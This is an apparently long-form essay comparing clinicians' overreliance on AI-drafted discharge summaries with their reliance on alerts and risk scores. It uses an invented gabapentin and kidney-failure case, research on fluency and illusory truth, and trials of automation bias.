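# Overreliance on AI-written clinical text compared with alerts and risk scores

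## Alerts, risk scores and drafted text, and what overreliance on each looks like

Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors, nurses and pharmacists information or advice about a particular patient while they work. For a long time it came mostly as alerts, which interrupt a clinician's action with a warning, and risk scores, which estimate numerically how likely a diagnosis or event is for one patient. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, have added drafts of discharge summaries and replies to patients, which a clinician checks, changes and then signs or sends. All of these outputs are sometimes wrong, and clinicians sometimes accept the errors. Researchers disagree about whether fluent prose makes this more likely. Some regard fluent prose as a new hazard, some think accepting errors is an old mistake that has little to do with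 prose, and some think written reasons help clinicians notice the machine's errors.

### One patient, three outputs

In an invented case, a 76-year-old woman comes into hospital with pneumonia. For years she has taken gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain, at 900 mg three times a day. Her kidneys work normally when she arrives, but by the sixth day they are failing, and her blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, has risen from 0.8 to 2.4 mg/dL. The kidneys also remove gabapentin, so her usual dose now builds up in her blood and may leave her drowsy, confused and liable to fall. Her lungs have cleared, and a junior doctor who has not yet seen the latest blood test is preparing to send her home.

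Suppose the hospital has an alert for this. When the doctor orders gabapentin for the patient to take home, a box covers the screen with a warning that the dose is too high for the patient's current kidney function. The doctor can remove the drug, or override the warning and type a reason. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) built alerts with the same two options, plus a link to a drug reference, for their experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*.

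A risk score would instead appear as a number next to the patient's name on the ward list, such as a 31% probability of a serious drug reaction within 30 days. It wouldn't name the drug or block an order.

The draft is a one-page discharge summary. It gives the pneumonia, the antibiotic and the follow-up X-ray correctly, but the fourth paragraph reads: "Kidney function remained normal throughout the admission. Continue gabapentin 900 mg three times daily." The model used the blood test from the first day and missed the later ones.

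The doctor has a different job in each case. An alert interrupts a choice she has already made, and she has to defend the choice or drop it. A score adds a number to a judgment she still has to make, and she must work out what the number is based on. A draft stands unless someone changes it. Nothing distinguishes a false sentence from the true ones around it, and once she signs, the patient's family doctor will read it as her own statement. Regulators rely on the doctor's review. The US Food and Drug Administration decides which decision support software counts as a medical device. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes several products that the agency does not intend to regulate as devices, including software that proposes a summary of a radiologist's findings, on the understanding that the output "should be reviewed, revised, and finalized" by a professional.

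The story flatters the alert and the score, since both happen to be right in it. Either could have been wrong, or missing.

### Why the false sentence reads like the true ones

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that statements in this text aren't labeled true or false, so the model learns only what fluent writing looks like. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns, but no pattern reveals a stranger's birthday. A model that hasn't learned the date can still write a fluent sentence that gives one. The technical paper behind that account, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), sets a lower bound on such errors. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only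 this first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach a model to admit doubt. But most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune models to score well end up with models that guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a journal article by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), makes the same argument. OpenAI's own figures for two of its older models show how much guessing can add to errors. On a set of short factual questions, o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time. Their shares of right answers were almost the same, at 24% and 22%.

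The kidney sentence is a slightly different kind of error, because the right answer was in the record given to the model. Kalai and colleagues note that researchers call such errors intrinsic, meaning that the output contradicts the prompt. In their example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in the word DEEPSEEK, which has one, across ten trials. Missing knowledge cannot explain that mistake. A clinician can check for intrinsic errors more easily than for invented facts about the outside world, because the chart holds the correct value.

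### Names for the mistakes

Overreliance means accepting a wrong output when a reasonable check would have revealed the error. A doctor overrelies on a draft summary if she signs it without opening the blood results, two clicks away, that would have shown it was wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser definition that counts every agreement with a wrong output. This is easier to measure in a laboratory, but it also includes doctors who could not have known the output was wrong. Underreliance means rejecting a correct output.

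| Output | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The warning rests on another patient's blood test, and the doctor stops a drug that her patient needs | The warning is right, and the doctor overrides it unread |
| Risk score | The score is 3% because it uses the blood test from day one, and the doctor drops her own worry about the kidneys | The score is 31% and right, and the doctor never looks for the cause |
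| Draft | The doctor signs the sentence about normal kidneys without opening the results | The draft is right, and the doctor discards it and writes a worse one from memory |

Both words describe behavior. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses this point in separating reliance from trust. A doctor may distrust the drafting software and still sign its draft because four other patients are waiting.

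Many of these acts come from automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy deserves. It can lead to a commission error, which is acting on wrong advice, or an omission error, which is missing a problem because the system did not point it out. If the doctor continues gabapentin at the full dose because the summary recommends it, she makes a commission error. If the summary had not mentioned the kidneys and she had not thought of them either, the same overdose would be an omission error. The two can be hard to tell apart with drafts, because a draft both states things and leaves things out, and the doctor signs all of it at once. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, predicts commission errors from drafted text, such as starting antiretroviral drugs too early in a patient with HIV, but it does not base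 this prediction on a count of errors.

Lyell and colleagues measured overreliance on alerts by asking 120 medical students in their last two years to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each case contained one drug that was clearly dangerous for that patient. The students missed the danger in 49% of cases with no alerts and 8% with correct alerts. In the remaining cases, the software gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one. The students missed the danger in 78% of these cases. They also left out the safe drug in 64%, compared with 7% when there were no alerts. They had a drug reference on the screen, and the researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check.

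These are large effects from a short, plain warning box, which is evidence against the idea that overreliance requires eloquent prose. However, the participants were students who were not treating real patients, and every faulty case combined a missing warning with a false one. The false warning may have distracted participants from the real danger, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from participants trusting the system to warn them of any danger.

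Engineers who study warning systems have separate words for the two responses. Compliance is acting when the system warns, and reliance is not acting when it is silent. The idea appears in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) as a possible split between two dimensions of trust, and Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, later built a general analysis on it. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, describe the behavior concretely. A compliant operator quickly turns from her current work to the alarm. A reliant one gets on with other tasks and counts on the system to tell her when something is wrong. The two are partly independent, so a ward could ignore most of its alerts and still assume that an order without an alert is safe. (This sense of "reliance"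 is narrower than the one inside "overreliance", which covers any acceptance of an output, spoken or silent.)

Drafted text doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. "Kidney function remained normal" is an explicit all-clear, which is neither a warning nor silence. All-clears may be the riskier kind of output. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 article, cites an earlier finding that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

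### When checking pays

Checking everything may not be the best policy for clinicians. In a study by Douer and Meyer, 60 students sorted rectangles into long and short, as a stand-in for spotting faulty factory goods, with the help of a red or green indicator. When the students could barely tell the rectangles apart and the indicator was good, the best strategy left only 12% of the decision to the person. The students' actual share was 46%, and they did worse than they could have because they gave the indicator too little weight. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) draws the general lesson that nobody can judge whether people overrely without first saying how much checking would be best.

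A simple rule gives one answer. Checking pays when

q × d × L > c

Here q is the clinician's estimate of the chance that the output contains an error, d is the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, L is the harm she avoids by finding it, and c is the time and effort that checking takes. L and c must be in the same unit.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the doctor believes one draft in twenty contains an error (q = 0.05). Checking the chart finds four errors in five (d = 0.8) and takes three minutes (c = 3). Errors range from a wrong date to a wrong dose, and finding one prevents harm equivalent to 200 minutes of staff time on average (L = 200). The left side is 0.05 × 0.8 × 200 = 8 minutes, which is more than 3, so she should check.

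The rule is a simplification. It treats a check as either done or skipped, when in practice people skim. It puts a patient's suffering and a doctor's minutes on one scale, though c falls on the doctor and most of L on the patient. And d is never quite 1. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". Nobody on a ward does the multiplication, but there is evidence that people respond to the terms. Vasconcelos and colleagues, who propose a cost-benefit account of this kind, had participants solve mazes with a simulated AI. Overreliance fell when correct answers earned participants more money and when the AI's explanations were easier to check. Time pressure raises c. The FDA does not accept that a clinician can independently review software's advice in a critical,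 time-sensitive decision, because she is unlikely to have the time.

The disagreement about prose is largely about which of these terms it changes. Researchers who see a new hazard say that prose lowers q, the doctor's estimate of how often a draft is wrong. Because the draft reads as if a careful colleague had written it, she comes to believe that one draft in a hundred is wrong, when the true rate is still one in twenty. By her estimate, a check would save an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × 200 = 1.6 minutes, less than the three minutes it would take, so she signs without checking. At the true error rate, each check she skips to save three minutes loses an expected eight.

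Those who think the error is old would ask how often the drafts are wrong before blaming the prose. If only one draft in a hundred is wrong, the doctor who signs without checking has judged correctly, and a sensible policy will still miss an occasional error. They would also look at c, the time a check takes. If the blood results are in another program that takes ten minutes to open and search, she will skip the check even with an accurate q of 0.05, because the expected loss from skipping it is 8 and the check takes 10. She would do the same with an alert or a score. A count of unchecked drafts therefore can't settle the disagreement unless we also know how often the drafts are wrong and how often clinicians think they are.

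People who expect written reasons to help argue that they raise d, the share of errors a check finds, and lower c, the time the check takes. Suppose the draft reads "kidney function normal (creatinine 0.8 mg/dL, day 1)". The doctor can see at a glance that the value is almost a week old. The check now takes half a minute and finds nine errors in ten. Even if she believes, because the prose is smooth, that only one draft in a hundred is wrong, the expected benefit of checking is 0.01 × 0.9 × 200 = 1.8 minutes, which is more than the 0.5 minutes it takes. Skipping the check would look worthwhile only if her estimate fell below about one in 360.

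## The view that fluent prose creates a new kind of overreliance

Written reasons can make a check quicker, but some researchers expect good writing to discourage checking, because readers see no need to check a text that is easy to read and sounds expert. Ibrahim and colleagues, who make the fullest case, write that language models are capable of "expert mimicry". The models produce citations, well-organized answers and confident phrasing, which in a human author would usually reflect some training. They also present invented claims as fluently as facts. Ibrahim and colleagues fear that people will end up "conflating stylistic polish with epistemic reliability", that is, treating good style as evidence that a claim is true. One of their examples is lawyers who filed a court brief without knowing that six of the cases it cited did not exist.

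NEJM Clinician uses the phrase "fluency trap" for the same danger in a summary of a trial with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT running GPT-4o, which is now an old model. One group received correct suggestions, and the other received suggestions to which the researchers had added clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted the chatbot, and those who saw the errors did significantly worse.

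The trial shows that wrong advice in fluent prose can mislead trained doctors who know something about AI. But both groups read fluent prose, so the trial can't show whether the fluency helped mislead them. To test that, researchers would have to give a third group the same wrong diagnoses presented as bare labels or scores, as some other trials have done.

### How a smooth draft could lead to an unchecked signature

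In the invented pneumonia case, one sentence of the draft summary wrongly described the kidneys as normal, and the next continued the full dose of gabapentin. The view that prose is to blame implies roughly this sequence:

1. The doctor reads the sentence without effort, and things that are easy to read tend to feel true.
2. The summary uses the right terms in the right order. It looks like the work of someone who knows medicine and has been through the chart.
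3. The normal kidneys supply a reason for continuing the drug. Having been handed one, the doctor is less inclined to look for a reason to stop it.
4. She never forms her own view of the kidneys. Had she written the summary herself, she would have had to look up the creatinine before she could write the sentence, and would have seen that it had tripled.

A risk score encourages this kind of overreliance less than fluent prose does. "31%" is at least as easy to read as a sentence, and that ease may also make it more convincing, but a number has no vocabulary to suggest a skilled author and gives no reason that might satisfy the doctor. An alert encourages it even less, because it disrupts her work and usually arrives after she has formed an opinion.

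None of the steps is necessary for overreliance. The medical students in the experiment by Lyell and colleagues made errors after seeing short, plain warning boxes. The view is plausible only as a claim that prose adds to a tendency people already have. The quality of the evidence varies considerably between steps.

### Why easy reading feels true

Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easy information feels to take in. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements about well-known and obscure cities, such as "Osorno is in Chile." Some statements appeared in strong blue or red on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the fainter statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones significantly more often.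 The effect was small, at about an eighth of a standard deviation.

Repetition has a larger effect. People rate a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a statement is easier to read the second time. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for weak or negative results from small studies, which seem to be missing from the record, they estimated the effect at 0.37 of a standard deviation, which they still call small. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that truth ratings rose with the number of repetitions.

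Hospital records are repetitive. The doctor may have read "kidney function normal" in the admission note and in the next two days' notes before she sees it in the draft. The phrase would be just as familiar to her if a colleague had written the summary. The best-supported of these effects therefore has the least to do with language models.

Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, explains why a feeling of ease influences judgment. People decide whether to accept a claim by considering whether others believe it, whether it fits with what they know, whether it is coherent, how much evidence supports it and whether the source is trustworthy. They can judge each of these slowly or quickly. The doctor could check the sentence about the kidneys against what she knows by going back over the blood results, or she could just notice whether it feels wrong. The quick method often works,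 since familiar and coherent claims are easier to read. It fails because people notice how easy a claim feels but are poor at telling whether the ease comes from a sound argument or from clear print.

Schwarz describes an experiment in which he and his co-author Song asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people know that the Ark was Noah's. The experimenters had warned participants that some questions might have no correct answer and told them to write "can't say" for those. When the question appeared in clear black type, 88% missed the error and answered "two", compared with 52% when it appeared in a gray script font that was hard to read.

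People overlook the wrong name in a question about Moses and the Ark because Moses, like Noah, is a biblical figure. An incorrect "normal" is just as easy to overlook in a summary of a patient who has recovered from pneumonia, because the word fits the context. The doctor in the invented case also has not seen the latest blood test, so she remembers nothing that contradicts the summary.

A doctor's training may help less than one would hope. Schwarz cites experiments by Fazio and colleagues in which participants rated statements as truer after repetition, even when they knew the statements were false. A statistical model of their answers suggested that they consulted their knowledge only when something felt wrong. A doctor can know that patients with failing kidneys need less gabapentin and still not think of it while reading a paragraph that is easy to follow. Schwarz adds that people rely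 more on such feelings when they are short of time.

Some psychologists doubt that ease explains these results. Ye and colleagues describe a theory in which repetition strengthens the links between ideas in memory, and the repeated statement seems true because its parts belong together. In another account, which *Illusory implications* traces to the psychologist Gilbert, people believe whatever they take in and have to make an effort to unbelieve it afterwards. If Gilbert is right, a doctor would believe a clumsy draft about as readily as a fluent one, provided the doctor understood it.

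### Scientific-sounding words and ready-made reasons

Clinical drafts are full of technical terms, which readers may take as a sign that the author knows the subject. In the closest well-known experiments, Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. Good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones restated the finding, according to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. Each kind appeared with or without neuroscience that added nothing to the explanation.

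*Idea Technology and Ideology* reports that participants rated explanations higher when they contained neuroscience, although experts thought the addition made the good ones worse. Bad explanations gained the most. In related studies, people who had to choose between a good and a bad explanation usually picked the good one, but they tended to fail when only the bad one mentioned the brain.

That finding is close to the worry about drafts, but Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, reported that attempts to replicate the persuasive power of neuroscience had largely failed. In their own experiments, readers praised or dismissed the same brain study depending on whether its result fit what they already believed. The failed replications listed in *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* mostly concern pictures of brains, so they cast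 somewhat less doubt on the result about words.

A more serious problem here is that *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* describes the effect as one found in people without advanced training. A doctor reading about kidneys has that training, so a technical term like "creatinine" is unlikely to sway her much. These experiments may be a better guide to how patients read a drafted message than to how doctors check one.

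There is less support for the idea that readers stop looking for information once a text gives them a reason. Schwarz mentions as a general observation that people stop looking once they have a satisfying explanation, but he applies it to how people explain their own feelings and does not discuss reasons supplied by a document. He also cites an experiment in which people who merely read arguments were more convinced the more arguments they read.

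*People's explanatory preferences* adds that feeling that one understands something often has little to do with whether the explanation is accurate. People even prefer an explanation that includes an empty label for the thing it explains. Suppose the patient is drowsy on the sixth day and the draft calls this "post-infectious fatigue". The phrase explains almost nothing, but the doctor may accept it and stop looking before she considers the gabapentin as a possible cause.

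### A draft that comes before the judgment

The last step in the sequence does not depend on an illusion. A doctor who writes a summary from scratch has to find out what to put in it. If she is given a draft, she can read and sign it without forming her own opinion about, for example, the patient's kidneys. She then cannot notice a disagreement between the draft and her own judgment, because she hasn't made one.

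Most research on advice assumes that people have an opinion before they see the advice. A participant answers a question, sees the advice and answers again, and the researchers measure how often or how far the answers change. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that language models don't fit this design. Older systems mostly produced a single label, A or B, which a person could accept or reject. A language model's response may include arguments for both. People work with it over many exchanges, and they may accept a paragraph's general point while rejecting one fact in it. By the time they decide, the text has influenced how they see the problem.

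Their description fits a long chat better than a discharge summary, which has a clear moment of decision because somebody signs it. But one signature may cover forty statements, and the doctor may have an independent view on only five. She accepts the other thirty-five by signing the page. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore want finer measures, such as how much of a draft survives into the final version, or how often people check it when researchers have planted errors.

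The argument that a draft takes away a moment of judgment is stronger than the one about feelings of ease, but it has much less to do with fluency. A draft in ugly bullet points or one written by a medical student would have the same effect. If this is the main cause of overreliance on drafts, making them plainer or rougher will do little good. It might help more to have the doctor note the patient's current kidney function and main drug changes before opening the draft, so that she has something to compare it with.

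### From trivia to discharge summaries

Most research on fluency has been done under conditions very different from those in a hospital. Experimenters have changed fonts, colors and the number of repetitions, but these are poor substitutes for the quality of prose. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* notes that most studies of repetition use sets of trivia statements. Ye and colleagues explain that experimenters typically choose statements whose truth participants are unlikely to know. Those participants have little except a feeling to go on, whereas a doctor can quickly check the patient's blood results.

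A further difficulty is that, by Schwarz's own account, people respond more to changes in ease than to a steady level of it, so an easy statement gains most when it follows a hard one. A model's draft is smooth throughout, so by this reasoning a false sentence should get no advantage over the true ones around it. An even style might still keep a doctor from pausing over a sentence and checking the chart, but that is a different effect, which the experiments with colored letters did not measure.

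The effect of repetition can also disappear when people judge whether claims are true on first seeing them. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, showed people 60 claims about products with made-up brand names, then mixed these with 60 new claims and asked how true each one was. The 527 people who had only read the first batch rated the repeated claims as truer than the new ones. Labels that marked some claims as advertising made no significant difference to these ratings. Another 519 people had rated the truth of each claim when they first saw it, and for them repetition made no significant difference.

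A doctor's review may not remove the effect, even though reviewing a draft involves judging its accuracy. People in the second group had to rate every claim, but nothing forces a doctor who has already reviewed ten drafts that day to rate every sentence of the next one. Bell and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the effect returned after a week. Attention to accuracy made participants less easily swayed, but the experiment could not test whether it made their judgments more correct. The brands did not exist, so nobody could know which claims were true.

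A preprint from January, *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026), raises doubt about the link between ease and belief. In two experiments, with 128 and 135 participants, people read six news headlines that earlier readers had found neither clearly real nor clearly fake. They gave either two or six reasons why each headline might be true, or why it might be false. Participants found it harder to give six reasons than two, as the researchers intended, but the number of reasons had no detectable effect on credibility in the first experiment, and a time limit in the second did not change that. If ease makes things credible, people who struggled to find six supporting reasons should have believed the headline less.

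The experiments only weakly test the worry about drafts, because they varied how hard it was to think of reasons, not how the headlines were worded. Even the easy version had a typical difficulty rating of almost 7 out of 9. Another result, from the first experiment, may be more useful. People who had listed reasons for a headline rated its credibility 4.9 out of 9 on average, compared with 3.7 for people who had listed reasons against it. The content of the reasons affected these ratings, but how easily they came to mind did not. That fits the third step in the sequence better than the first. A draft that gives only reasons for its conclusion could sway the doctor toward it, though participants in these experiments had to think of the reasons themselves.

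Readers are also sometimes right to trust a text more because it is easy to follow. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a coherent, logically valid argument is easier to follow than a muddled one and may deserve more belief. If a draft is easy to follow because it puts the events of the admission in the right order, it is reasonable for the doctor to trust it a little more.

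Ibrahim and colleagues concede that evidence of harm from overreliance on language models is limited and consists largely of isolated cases, which they attribute partly to a lack of good ways to measure it. They may be right, but a lack of measurements isn't evidence for the view. They also used three language models to sort 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, by whether people had relied on a system without adequate checks. The number of such incidents rose as AI spread, but the paper describes their share of all incidents as "sustained" over the past decade. A new and stronger form of overreliance might be expected to have raised that share after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. However, the tally covers every kind of AI and includes only failures that somebody reported, so it is weak evidence either way.

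### Polish that takes no effort

Doctors have always written fluent notes with mistakes in them. The best argument that fluency has now become a hazard is that readers could once infer something about an author from good writing. Henestrosa (2025), in *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication*, observes that texts traditionally took human effort, and that a model's text can be linguistically flawless but inaccurate. Hassan and Barber similarly explain the illusory truth effect by noting that information that is easy to process is often true, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth.

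A hypothetical example shows what happens when smooth prose is no longer a sign of a sound summary. Suppose a hospital's doctors write 1,000 discharge summaries, and 100 contain a serious error. Rushed or unsure authors tend to write badly, so 80% of the sound summaries read smoothly but only 40% of the faulty ones do.

| | Sound | Faulty | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads smoothly | 720 | 40 | 1 in 19 |
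| Reads roughly | 180 | 60 | 1 in 4 |

A senior doctor with limited time checks only the 240 rough summaries. If she catches every error in them, she finds 60 of the 100.

Now a language model writes all 1,000 summaries. It makes just as many errors, but every summary reads smoothly. If the senior doctor keeps to her old habit, she checks none of them and finds no errors. If she realizes that smoothness no longer indicates accuracy and picks 240 summaries at random, she can expect to find 24 errors. Even a reader who doesn't overtrust the software does worse than before, because she can no longer use the writing style to choose which summaries to check. Alerts and risk scores never offered that clue. A score of 3% looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so readers never learned to judge it by its style.

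The example assumes that rough notes by human authors contain more errors, which is plausible but needs to be checked by counting them. It also matters whether readers keep the old habit when they know a machine wrote the text. Henestrosa's experiments suggest that they might, since readers of science journalism found AI and human authors about equally credible, and information about the strengths or limits of AI hardly changed their ratings.

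In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) also describe a "fluency trap", in which people judge who wrote a text from cues such as detail and fluency. They collected 918 ratings of short news texts from 154 participants. On average, participants found the machine-written texts just as legitimate as the human ones. Loth and colleagues did not measure how fluent the texts were, so they can't show that fluency was the reason. In both studies, readers gave machines about as much credit as people, not more, but that would be enough for the old habit to mislead the senior doctor.

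The example's other assumption is that the model makes as many errors as the doctors do. After the senior doctor checks their rough summaries, 40 errors remain. If a model made only 30 errors of the same seriousness in 1,000 drafts, patients would be safer with the drafts even if nobody checked them. If it made 60, she would have to find 20 to do as well as before, but random checks of 240 drafts would find only about 14.

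## Two opposing views, that the error is old and that written reasons help

People who think the error is old argue that clinicians accept wrong information when its source is usually right or when checking is slow, and that it makes little difference whether the information comes as a sentence, a label or a spoken remark. Their view implies that the senior doctor with 1,000 smooth summaries would have much the same problem if her colleagues had written them all in the same style. Other researchers reject the worry about prose because, they argue, readers can check a written reason but not a bare number.

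### What the trial with planted errors measured

Qazi and colleagues ran the trial of 44 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 20 hours of training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for the six invented cases. For the 22 who received flawed advice, three of ChatGPT's six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Both groups could also use ordinary diagnostic references.

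Under the plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants gave three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing who had seen the errors. The average score was 84.9% with the unmodified text and 73.3% with the flawed text. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the choice of the most likely diagnosis, it was 18.3 points. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, have since tested ways to reduce the effect.

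The gap was probably larger on the flawed cases than on average. If the average covers all six cases, and the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered ones, the gap on the three flawed cases would be about 28 points. It may have been larger still among the physicians who read the flawed text, since about 30% of participants never consulted the chatbot.

The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so the 28-point gap may include the benefit of correct text as well as the harm of flawed text. Suppose physicians would score 70% on such cases on their own, and correct text raises that to 85% while flawed text lowers it to 57%. Then 15 of the 28 points are benefit and 13 are harm. With a different unaided score, the gap could be nearly all benefit or nearly all harm. Some harm seems likely, though. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education,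 describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy below its level without AI.

The term "automation bias" is also a problem. The registered plan treats a bigger gap between the groups as stronger bias, but a physician who relied on ChatGPT exactly as much as its accuracy justified would still do worse when it was wrong.

### The same mistake from a colleague

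Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu reply that wrong information from a human colleague misleads in the same way. In the invented pneumonia case, suppose the night doctor has seen only the first day's blood test and says at handover, "Her kidneys are fine." The doctor preparing the discharge would probably continue the gabapentin at the full dose, even though no AI was involved. If they are right, the trial used a chatbot but measured how doctors respond to bad advice in general.

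This is a good argument against the idea that doctors have a special weakness for machines, but a much weaker one against the idea that prose misleads them more than a bare score does. A colleague also talks in sentences, uses the right terms and gives reasons, so a colleague and a chatbot could be equally misleading and both be worse than a bare score. The Pakistani trial compared only wrong text with right text. To test whether prose is more misleading, researchers would have to add bare labels and a colleague's explanation of the same wrong diagnosis.

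Another difference between a colleague and drafting software is that doctors learn which colleagues' handovers to double-check. They can also ask the night doctor which blood test she looked at, and if she hesitates, they may infer that she is unsure.

### Short outputs that misled clinicians

Older research supports the view that the error is old more than the view that written reasons help, because the outputs studied were often too short to be eloquent. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies of automated advice in healthcare, aviation and other fields, years before clinicians had chatbots. They found that wrong advice from clinical decision support raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. If doctors would otherwise get 20 decisions in 100 wrong, that means about 25. Trust, confidence, experience, workload and time pressure were among the factors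 that seemed to matter, and all of them could affect how a clinician responds to a one-line warning.

Machines that read electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity, print a diagnosis of a few words. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong printed diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% this led to unnecessary drugs to steady the heartbeat or prevent clots.

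*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard code for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and the radiologists believed that a new AI system had made the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

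| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A single code on a screen lowered even the most experienced readers' scores by about 37 points. That is more than the rough estimate of 28 points for ChatGPT's flawed text, but the tasks and scoring were too different to conclude that labels have a larger effect than prose. The result does show that a large effect can occur without prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, and adds that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

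### How one way of learning leads to opposite habits

Clinicians override most alerts, which is odd if a bare code can sway an experienced radiologist. People who blame prose say that a draft is more persuasive than a blunt alert. People who think the error is old say that clinicians learn to repeat whatever response has usually been right.

Suppose 10 of every 100 alerts on a ward are warranted, and 5 of every 100 drafts contain a serious error. A doctor too busy to check each one could settle on one response for all alerts and one for all drafts.

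| | Right if she dismisses them all | Right if she accepts them all |
|---|---|---|
| 100 alerts, 10 of them warranted | 90 times | 10 times |
| 100 drafts, 5 of them seriously wrong | 5 times | 95 times |

On this account, experience alone teaches a clinician to dismiss alerts and sign drafts, though an observer might conclude that she distrusts warnings and is swayed by good writing. If the account is right, she would keep signing even if the hospital replaced its drafts with bare lists of facts, as long as the error rate stayed the same.

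A habit that is right 95 times in 100 isn't necessarily a good one. Experience teaches her how often a response works, but much less about what happens when it fails. With the checking time and harm assumed earlier, checking every draft would still save an expected eight minutes for every three minutes she spends checking. Checking every alert would also be worthwhile if some of the ten warranted ones concern a dangerous dose.

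Her experience may also mislead her. She usually recognizes a pointless alert immediately, because she knows why she ordered the drug. But another doctor may find an error in a signed summary weeks later, or no one may ever find it. If she hears about only one of the five serious errors in a hundred drafts, she will conclude that one draft in a hundred is wrong. Missing feedback could therefore lower her estimate of the error rate as much as smooth writing is supposed to, even if every draft were clumsy.

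Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tested part of this. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range. Some had no help, some had an aid that was always right, and some had one of two faulty aids. All the aids gave the same alert, a synthesized voice saying "one".

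The gauge failed in 40 of the 80 scored trials. One faulty aid announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The other gave no false alarms but announced only 8 of the failures. Both aids were therefore right in 48 of the 80 trials, and their alerts were worded the same way, so any difference between their users came from the kind of mistake the aid made.

When an alert was genuine, students whose aid often gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.37 seconds for students whose aid often missed failures. The students went along with 35% of the false alarms but only 5% of the misses, because those who expected misses kept watching the gauge.

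This fits the idea that people adapt to the pattern of a system's errors, but the experiment was unlike hospital work in several ways. The researchers had told the students which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether they had been right. Nobody does this for a doctor who signs a summary. The students who got false alarms also still responded to 93% of the genuine alerts, though more slowly, apparently because they looked at the gauge first, whereas clinicians often dismiss alerts outright. And an aid that misses four failures in five practically forces people to check, unlike a drafting tool that is wrong five times in a hundred. For that kind of tool, a better guide is the finding reported in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that people are least likely to catch errors in a system that has generally been reliable,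 when they have several tasks at once and are at the end of a shift.

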